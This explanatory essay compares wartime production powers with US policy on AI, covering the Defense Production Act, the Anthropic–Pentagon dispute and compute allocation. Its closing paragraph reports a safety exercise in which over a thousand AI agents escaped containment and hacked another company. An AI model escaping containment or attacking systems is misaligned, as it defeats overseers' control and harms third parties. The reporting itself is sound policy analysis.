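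Under the priorities power, he suggests, the government could reserve general-purpose chip-making capacity for national security, since companies increasingly want chips designed for their own products. In a crisis, it could put its own work first in line for cloud computing, and it might need to route electricity to data centers. Title III money could help build American chip plants and support an American maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only one company, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. He also suggests guaranteed purchases of labeled data, the examples AI systems learn from.

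Baker also wanted the government to use its power to survey companies, which he thought could help officials foresee a breakthrough. The Commerce Department had not published an assessment of American AI since 1994. He also pointed to a little-used section of the Act that lets the president employ experts without pay and train a reserve of executives, a modern version of the dollar-a-year men. It addresses the gap between government and industry pay. A new computer science PhD could earn as much as $600,000 at a leading technology company, while the Act's special hiring rules allowed at most about $207,000.

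He did not call for immediate use of allocation, the Board's defining power. He wrote that it might suit an emergency such as a war, or a rival's sudden "AI breakout" that gave that rival a decisive advantage. In the meantime, he wanted Congress, companies and universities to settle what the law allowed, so that nobody would be litigating it during an emergency.

Parts of this agenda have since appeared in policy, though not necessarily because of Baker. Biden used the Act in 2023 to demand reports from AI developers. In April 2026, Trump issued two determinations under the Act on grid equipment and large-scale energy infrastructure. *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) discusses these determinations in connection with powering data centers.

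### The Manhattan Project is a different precedent

The better-known proposals for AI take the atomic bomb program as their model instead. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 officials would be asking whether the country needed a government-led program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and he expected them to say yes. As TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarizes his view, AI companies would in effect become part of a national security project, and the government might nationalize them. Aschenbrenner argued that no government would leave superintelligence to a startup, just as none would have let a startup improvise the atomic bomb.

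In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI as the first item on its list (quoted in Berg and Ho, 2025). The Energy Department, which has its origins in the Manhattan Project, has also repeatedly made the comparison. Seven months after the Commission reported, Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get* described a national project as a growing possibility and estimated that one could speed up the growth of AI compute by about two years.

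The two wartime models differ in almost every respect that matters to an AI company:

| | Manhattan Project | War Production Board |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One new weapon | Enough of everything the war needed |
| Customer | The government alone | The services, allies, railroads, farms and households |
| Role of private firms | Built and ran secret government plants under contract | Ran their own business under published rules, and sometimes public plants |
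| Main uncertainty | Whether the design would work | Who should go without scarce materials |
| Approximate size | $2 billion | $185 billion of production |

The War Production Board dealt with factories that had been "turning out automobiles, large and small appliances", according to the Department of War's *During WWII, Industries Transitioned From Peacetime to Wartime Production*. The Army's bomb program had no civilian product to displace and no other buyers. An AI company is more like the Board's factories because it already has customers. A government that wanted to be its only customer would have to stop it from serving the others or build a separate program.

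But the Manhattan Project still relied on priority ratings for its materials, and the Commission seems to have understood this. Along with its AGI program, it recommended multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies and a DX rating for items the AI industry needs. So its proposal took its name and goal from the Manhattan Project but some of its methods from the War Production Board.

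*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, combines elements of the War Production Board and the Manhattan Project. In it, the president uses the Defense Production Act to give the leading developer its rivals' compute. The Act descends from the Board's legal powers, but the Board used those powers to divide materials among thousands of firms. Concentrating a scarce resource in one developer is closer to the Manhattan Project.

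### The objections and the replies

Many opponents of the Act fear commandeering. Baker reports that in 2020 this fear contributed to opposition from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which warned of a step toward nationalizing industry. He answers that the Act is a set of separate powers, several of them narrow. He notes that most of them expire unless Congress renews them, firms can go to court, only the president can make some findings, and nothing obliges a company to sell below fair market value. This is a good answer for loans and surveys but a weaker one for allocation, where Baker himself calls the statute's language broad, "if not breathtaking".

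The economist Tyler Cowen raises a different objection, about speed. According to TBPN Digest, he argues that the United States would lose the technological race if it nationalized AI development or slowed it down. The wartime record partly supports him, since the Army and the Board spent much of 1942 fighting over the size of the program, but munitions output still rose very fast that year. He is also objecting to nationalization, which the Board hardly practiced.

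Others worry that the government would be too generous to the companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that AI's promoters invoke the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program to win ambitious and unconditional public support and make any limit on corporate power look unpatriotic. It argues that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country competitive. This criticism could apply to the Commission's plan for large contracts with the leading companies. An advocate could reply that the government went to the biggest firms in 1942 because they could produce at scale soonest, and that it kept ownership of many of the plants it paid for. But few of the AI proposals specify what the public would own or control in return.

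A few writers want the government to take over the AI companies. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, published on 2 November 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for nationalizing them to take what he considers a dangerous enterprise out of private hands as it embeds itself in the security state. His aim differs from that of the Board and the bomb program, which were meant to increase production, because he is not trying to get more AI built.

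## How has the US government used production powers on AI companies?

The US government has formally used its production powers on AI companies once, in 2023, when Joe Biden required reports on their largest models and computing clusters. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to go much further by issuing a compulsory order to Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He never issued the order and instead tried to shut Anthropic out of government business. Otherwise Donald Trump's administration has mostly sought agreements with the industry. No president is known to have allocated an AI company's computing power or forced an AI company to accept a contract it had refused.

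### Biden's reporting rule

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI safety, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports "in accordance with the Defense Production Act" (Federal Register, 2023).

The rule covered companies that were developing, or meant to develop, "dual-use foundation models". This was Biden's term for general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Each company had to tell the government about:

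- training runs under way or planned, and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numerical parameters that help determine its outputs, and how it protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior, and what it had done to reduce the risks.

Until the government published guidance on testing, companies had to report any tests they had run on certain dangers, such as whether a model could copy itself or help people find and exploit software flaws. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

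Biden left the exact thresholds to the Commerce Department but set temporary ones. These covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also covered clusters whose machines sat in one data center, shared a fast network and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

At full theoretical speed, a cluster just large enough to report would reach the model threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. At a third of that speed, it would take about five weeks. The department would therefore learn about most of the machines that could train such a model quickly, even if their owners had no plans to do so.

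Critics objected that Congress had passed the Act to help the government obtain what it needed for national defense, and that Biden was using it to supervise products the government was not buying. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, noted that he was relying on a "Cold War–era law", and Republicans called the requirement overreach.

The objection is weaker for clusters than for safety tests, because the Commerce Department already surveys manufacturers about their capacity, and asking who owns a large cluster is a similar question. Red-team results are closer to what a product safety regulator would want, though officials would also need them to decide whether the country could rely on a model. Biden also used a separate law on economic emergencies, rather than the Act, for section 4.2's proposed rules on foreigners who rent American cloud computing to train large models.

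Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 only required companies to report information. It gave the Commerce Department no power to delay a training run or move chips from one company to another, so a company that reported an alarming test result had done what the section required. The War Production Board collected far more information under its Production Requirements Plan, and then used it to ration metal.

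Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The power Biden had used remained, so a later president could require similar reports for as long as Congress keeps that part of the Act in force.

### An emergency claim on computing power

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of policies for federal agencies. It recommended that the Defense Department prioritize agreements with cloud companies and other operators of computing infrastructure to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency", so that the military could make full use of AI during a major conflict.

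The provision refers to agreements and does not mention the Defense Production Act, so it was not a plan to commandeer data centers. It created no duty for any company and left open how much computing power the military would get, how quickly and at what price.

Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 chips, rents 900 to customers and has promised the Defense Department 300 in an emergency. In an emergency, it could supply its 100 idle chips but would have to take the other 200 from customers. If the department had placed a rated order under the Act, the law would protect the company against those customers' claims. With only an ordinary agreement, the company would need a clause in its customer contracts that let it take the chips back.

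Unlike a priority rating, however, a contract for 300 chips would cap the quantity, much as an allotment did under the Controlled Materials Plan, so the cloud company could plan around it. But the agreement would bind only companies that signed it. The Board could allocate any scarce facility whether or not its owner had agreed, and a president can still do so under Title I of the Act, subject to its conditions.

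### The ultimatum to Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Much of what is publicly known about the dispute that followed comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts.

Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means weapons that select and attack people without a human making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

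For about two years the limits caused little trouble. The department's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, while the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered similar wording for all of the department's AI contracts.

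Hegseth argued that Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. He told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues on practical grounds that commanders cannot be sure what they will be able to do with a critical technology if its supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

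Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". If he was right, a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it appeared to. Hegseth could answer that changing the law was a job for Congress, and that a company with doubts about a customer could decline to sell. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

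On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but set a deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

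Two days later Amodei answered publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### What could the Act compel?

The threat to use the Defense Production Act raised a legal question that the pandemic had left open, whether the government can make a company supply something it does not normally sell. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that the answer depends on exactly what the government demanded. His analysis, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, appeared the day after the meeting and concedes a good deal to the government, though he later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

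The easiest demand would have been for faster access to the standard version of Claude. The government could use a priority rating to put its requests ahead of other customers'. Rozenshtein thinks this power is well established, and the Defense Department already uses it for software. But Hegseth had no trouble getting access to Claude, so priority would not have helped him.

He wanted Claude without the two contractual limits, and each side has a respectable argument. The government could say that the product would not change, since the model's weights and abilities would stay the same and only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of its service, and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them.

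The Commerce Department's rules on rated orders seem to favor Anthropic. Unless the department directs otherwise, a company may refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. The government might therefore use its allocation power instead, which lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary.

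Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees but thinks the breadth of the allocation clause tilts the argument toward the government. Lin's findings also support the government's case somewhat, because a limit that Anthropic could neither monitor nor enforce looks more like a term of sale than part of the product.

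In the most extreme case, Hegseth could have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in refusals and values. A retrained model is much harder to call the same product. Jamie Baker, a former military judge whose work on the Defense Production Act Rozenshtein uses, notes that agencies such as FEMA have read the Act as letting them order goods a company does not ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to grant that power. The Supreme Court has also grown skeptical of officials who claim vast powers under vague laws, and it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs partly for that reason.

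The Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, so the government could reply that retraining qualifies.

Rozenshtein compares this demand with the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one case a judge refused, concluding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI had relied on an old statute that mainly fills gaps in court procedure. The Defense Production Act gives the government power over industry, so the government would start from a stronger position, but it would also face a new objection. If a company's choices in training a model count as speech, an order to retrain it might violate the First Amendment by forcing the company to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled that question.

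In practice, the military's demands about contract terms and about the model itself might have been hard to separate. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had some prompts refused in 2025 because it was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model instead of the government version. A contract for "all lawful uses" would not by itself stop a model from refusing, so the military might have gotten the terms it wanted and then found that it also wanted a different model.

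The War Production Board would have had an easier time, at least under the statute. Section 2(a) let it require firms to accept defense contracts, and it could also press a reluctant firm by, for example, withholding materials for its civilian products. The Board changed products directly too, as with its order on copper in fuses, but mostly through prohibitions. A fuse maker who disliked the order could stop making fuses, whereas an order to retrain Claude would have required Anthropic to build something it objected to.

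Hegseth would not have needed to win any of these arguments if the threat alone had changed Anthropic's mind. Refusing a formal order would risk criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to obey one under protest and immediately go to court. Several competitors had reportedly already accepted the department's terms, leaving Anthropic isolated. But Anthropic did not give in, and Hegseth did not issue the order.

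### From compulsion to exclusion

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that depended on it, such as Defense, would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

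Within hours, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI service, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with the company. The Treasury and the National Nuclear Security Administration followed early the next week.

This was the opposite of a production order. Hegseth had said that he might declare Anthropic so essential that the government could compel its services, but three days later he declared it a danger. Officials did not act as though they believed it was a danger, either. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, the under secretary who had written the case against the company emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April the government was discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, for cybersecurity, and according to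 news reports the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

Part of the announcements did resemble compulsion. Hegseth declared that Anthropic "will continue" to serve his department for up to six months, and Trump threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company was not helpful. Neither cited a law that would let him force a company to keep working, though the Defense Production Act would have been the obvious candidate. Anthropic had already offered to help with a transition, so the government did not need to test whether it had that power.

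### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because officials had relied on two different procurement laws. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers the second case.

| | District court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, and the designation under a defense procurement law | The designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
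| First ruling in 2026 | 26 March: Lin blocks the measures while the case continues | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling in 2026 | 27 August: Anthropic wins on most of its claims | 25 September: the government wins, two to one |

Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public, which violated the First Amendment. She held that they should have given the company a chance to respond before acting. The defense procurement law deals with the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system, and Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic had tried or planned to do so. Anthropic could not access a model once the department had installed it. By the time of her ruling, the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could, and instead argued that a future version of Claude might arrive "poisoned". Lin also found nothing in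 the law that allowed Hegseth to bar defense contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

Anthropic did not win everything. Citing the 1952 steel seizure case, it had argued that Trump had no authority to tell every agency to stop using its products, but Lin ruled that the company had not proved this. She also left the department free to drop Claude by lawful means.

The appeals court deferred much more to the military. In April, with the country at war, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtains AI. At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao stressed that nobody can fully predict what a model will do. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In September,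 Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and saw no evidence of malice.

Rao's point is true of every large model, so it is a weak reason for singling out one company. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than similar models. The remaining issue was trust, and the judges disagreed about how far to defer to a defense secretary on it. The majority could reasonably say that judges are badly placed to decide whether the military should trust a supplier in wartime. Lin's reply is that the evidence of distrust appeared only after the public quarrel.

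The rulings concern different laws, so they do not cancel each other. As of November, the designation under the 2018 act remained in force, while Lin's decision blocked the wider ban. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear its case. The company warned that the decision put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Congress might also settle the question. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported that a defense bill in July contained language against designating a domestic company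 a risk for declining contract terms.

The Board also cut companies off, but only for breaking a rule and after offering a hearing. Anthropic was cut off after declining a change to its contract, with no chance to respond first. Lin's finding of retaliation comes close to the situation Justice Douglas warned about in the *Steuart* case, although the power in dispute was over government purchases rather than oil supplies.

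### The voluntary route

After its quarrel with Anthropic, the administration moved toward closer but voluntary supervision of AI. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to share their most capable models with the government for up to 30 days before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have asked for 90 days, and that Trump withdrew it in May out of concern that it would slow American companies in competing with China. The order includes classified government review of the models but does not require a license or official clearance before release.

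Some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked 16 months earlier. Trump wanted access to the models themselves, which goes further than the reports about models in Biden's order, although those reports were compulsory.

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX joined Trump at the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Four days earlier, the appeals court had upheld Anthropic's designation as a risk. The vice president emphasized that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and supervision by their boards.

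Early in December, members of Trump's AI task force met the six companies and set deadlines. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also set a January date for reviews by their boards, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

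The dates give outsiders something to check, which many voluntary promises do not. But the companies are to choose their auditors a month before the standards for the controls are ready. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the audit promise and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is fair, though she runs a firm that sells such accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

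During the war, the government sent auditors into contractors' factories, and willfully breaking a Board order was a crime. Under the accord, each company picks and pays its own auditor. A company that misses the December deadline will not have broken an order, though it will face embarrassment and perhaps Trump's anger.

The purposes also differ. The Board wanted more output and checked firms mainly to make sure that scarce materials went where it had allocated them. The accord's signers have promised to check that their products are safe, and the federal government is not telling them how many models to train or whom to serve.

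The White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The Defense Production Act would help only a little. Trump could use its information power to demand audit results, much as Biden demanded red-team results, but he would face the objection that Republicans raised in 2023. Priority ratings would not help, because they determine which customers' orders a company fills first. He would probably need a new law to require an audit before release or to stop a company from releasing a model that failed one.

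## Would the Board's methods work on chips, data centers and AI models?

The War Production Board's methods would work better for dividing up AI chips than for making more of them quickly, and they would work worst on AI models. The US government has authority over the companies that design most of the chips and the data centers that hold most of them, but little direct authority over the Taiwanese and South Korean plants that make most of the parts. A new plant also takes years to build.

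### Conversion

Few companies make the parts of an AI chip, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the logic wafers, thin discs of silicon that carry the computing circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the logic at high speed. TSMC then joins the logic and memory in a step called advanced packaging. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

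A typewriter company could make rifle parts in 1942 because it already made small, precise metal parts. No car or appliance factory has a similar head start on advanced chips. Chipmakers do convert equipment, but mostly between neighboring generations of technology, which they label in nanometers, with lower numbers for newer ones. TSMC says in the transcript of its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it is converting 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer work. It also plans to wind down two old plants and reuse their space for its newest products, but it does not mention reusing the machines, presumably because they could not make those products.

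TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told analysts in April 2026 that a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, according to the trade site SemiWiki. On that schedule, a plant begun on the day of Pearl Harbor would have reached full output between December 1944 and December 1946. The Army's shell-loading plants took nine months on average. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop the technology for a new generation of chips, build the capacity and ramp it up, with "no shortcuts".

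TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build plants in the United States. Its first Arizona plant was still increasing output in July 2026, after five years of construction, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). The second should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (张), an account of the company's October earnings call. The third is due to receive equipment in September 2027.

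A government might shorten some of this delay by speeding up permits or giving a plant first claim on scarce tools. But TSMC already has money, customers and a strong incentive to move fast. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on capacity in 2026 and has committed $265 billion to Arizona. In July its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said the company did not expect bottlenecks in its expansion plans. The remaining delay seems to come mainly from the work itself, which a priority rating would do little to shorten.

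Most of the newest capacity will also stay in Taiwan for years. TSMC is building 13 advanced plants there and five or six abroad. It starts each new generation in Taiwan because production has to stay close to its research staff. The 2-nanometer generation entered volume production there in late 2025, while the second Arizona plant will make 3-nanometer chips. TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026) reports that Taiwan's economics minister counted 16 plants built or planned on the island and said the United States could never match that number. The minister had a domestic audience to reassure, but TSMC also plans to build most of its new advanced plants in Taiwan.

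Rubber is therefore a closer wartime parallel to chips than steel is. After Japan cut off most crude rubber imports, the government paid for a synthetic rubber industry, which took about three years to build. A blockade of Taiwan could do similar damage to the chip supply. The United States would start with a few plants in Arizona, whereas the rubber program started with almost none, but Wei's schedule suggests that replacing the lost chips would take longer than three years. China would suffer too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks.

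The closest equivalent to the 1942 car ban would be a limit on production of new phones and computers. In 2024 and 2025 the four leading US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11 percent of the world's most advanced logic wafers, while phones, PCs and networking chips used much of the rest. Cutting those products would free wafers without a new plant. But the same four companies already used 80 to 85 percent of advanced packaging and, in the second half of 2025, nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. The three memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Chips made from the extra wafers couldn't be finished until more memory was available, much as some wartime shipyards had steel but no valves. The limit might help more in a few years, when AI chips move to the 3-nanometer generation and logic becomes scarcer.

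Shifting chip production from phones to AI would need Taiwan's help. The Commerce Department could probably limit what American phone companies order, but it could not make TSMC give the freed capacity at its plants in Taiwan to Nvidia. The United States has had more success blocking foreign sales than it could expect from ordering foreign production. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new US export controls effectively closed that market.

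Public money might also matter less than it did in 1940, when firms would not build without it. Chip buyers now give suppliers the kind of guarantee Roosevelt's officials gave. Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including ASML's machines. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). But private buyers pay for capacity they expect to use. A spare plant in Arizona, kept as insurance against the loss of Taiwan, would earn little in normal times, so it is the best candidate for the government to build and own, as the Defense Plant Corporation did with its plants.

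Data centers would be easier to redirect. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and owners can change what much of it does without retooling. Google and Meta, for example, use AI chips to recommend content and choose ads as well as to train models. If the government ordered them to switch some of those chips to military work, the change might take days or weeks, whereas the car industry needed about six months to convert. Chips spread across many small sites would be of little use for one very large training run, though they could still run finished models.

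### Allocating compute

The Controlled Materials Plan worked because a few metals went into almost everything and the Board could count them at the mills. Compute goes into far fewer products, so a government that controlled it would control AI and little else. But compute is easy to count at the source, because even fewer companies supply it than supplied the metals. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped about 65.5 percent of the compute sold by the five largest designers, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

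The usual unit of AI computing power is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of simple calculations a chip can do per second at its peak by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. A recent Google chip, the TPUv7, can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

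Counting chips alone would mislead a planner. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total compute doubled because newer models made up more of the shipments. Outsiders' estimates are rough, and the high end is often twice the low end. The government could use the Defense Production Act to require exact figures from the chip designers.

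Even with an exact count, one unit cannot always replace another, which was also true of steel tonnage. An AI developer whose software runs on Nvidia chips cannot immediately move it to Google's, and chips with the same peak speed can perform very differently in practice. A compute plan would need a separate allotment for each main type of chip and some way to match chips with memory, power and buildings.

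### One quarter's chips, as an illustration

Suppose the government had divided the chips from the fourth quarter of 2025. A published estimate puts shipments at 2.96 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD and 221,000 from Amazon, or about 4.38 million in all, leaving out Huawei because it is Chinese. The claims and allotments in the table are invented.

| Claimant | Claim (thousand H100-equivalents) | Allotment (thousand) |
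|---|---:|---:|
| Military and intelligence agencies | 600 | 550 |
| Universities and national laboratories | 500 | 350 |
| Commercial users | 4,000 | 2,900 |
| Allied governments and companies | 900 | 800 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,600 |

Claims total 137 percent of supply, and allotments total 105 percent. As in 1943, the committee promises slightly more than it expects to have, because some claimants will not have power or buildings ready in time.

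An agency, perhaps the Commerce Department, would then divide the commercial allotment. It might give 1,200,000 to one cloud company, 900,000 to a second, 500,000 to a third and 300,000 to everyone else. The first company might keep 400,000 for its own products, reserve 500,000 for an AI developer that rents from it, and leave 300,000 for its smaller customers. Each order would carry an allotment number, and the chip designers would fill only orders that had one.

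Google and Amazon would complicate this because they design chips for their own data centers. In 2025 Google was the only direct customer for its chips. The two companies supplied more than a quarter of the compute in the example. Officials would have to either let them keep that compute or treat them like the steel mills that had to sell most of their output to others.

Unlike a steel plate, which is used up in one ship, a chip goes on working for years, so the plan would also miss chips already in use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of around 20 million. Allocating the quarter's shipments would therefore leave more than three-quarters of existing compute outside the plan.

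That gap would shrink fast if supply kept growing. Epoch AI reports that the compute sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. If quarterly sales start at 4.5 million, including Huawei's, the next three quarters would bring about 5.7, 7.1 and 9 million, almost 22 million in all. In less than a year, the new chips would have more compute than everything installed before. The Act's allocation power also covers facilities, so a president could try to allocate the older data centers, though that would disrupt customers who had already paid for them.

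Renting is harder to control. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company. An allotment that followed the hardware would therefore reach the cloud company but not its customers. Officials could use cloud companies' billing records to allot computing time instead, but they would then be deciding hour by hour who could run what. The Board dropped much of its component tracing because the paperwork had become unworkable, and computing time changes hands far more often than valves did.

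Some of the allied allotment might also reach rivals. Chinese companies can generally rent cloud compute outside China under current US rules, subject to restrictions on certain users and uses, according to Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling*. An American developer that received a small allotment could also try to rent abroad, from a foreign company that had bought its chips before the plan began. Smuggling would divert fewer chips. One estimate is that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, compared with 4.4 million H100-equivalents in the single quarter of the example.

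The wartime plan also had flaws, such as inflated claims. A compute plan with similar flaws could still direct a large share of new chips to the claimants the government preferred, but it would be much less effective at preventing a particular developer from getting any chips.

### Limits

The Board stopped some production, though people usually cite it as an example of how to speed production up. It halted car production for more than three years and closed the gold mines. People who want to restrict AI training can therefore cite it as a precedent, as can people who want to expand it.

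The Board banned car production because the war needed the steel, rubber and factories, not because it thought cars were too dangerous to build, and everyone expected production to resume. A president could use the allocation power to cap the chips in commercial training runs if the military needed those chips. If the real aim was to prevent a dangerous model, a court might ask whether the order had anything to do with shortage. The gold mine order survived a similar mismatch, but that case was about compensation for a wartime order that had already ended.

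People who want to stop AI development because they think it is dangerous have therefore mostly turned to Congress. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

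How much a ban on superintelligence stopped would depend on its definition. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Some current models may already meet the first test, depending on how many tasks count as a broad range. The Board had an easier job because an inspector could tell a passenger car from a truck, while a model's abilities often become clear only after training.

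Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that support for the bill was unclear and that its sponsors had cited a safety exercise in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That incident supports stricter testing at least as well as it supports a permanent ban.
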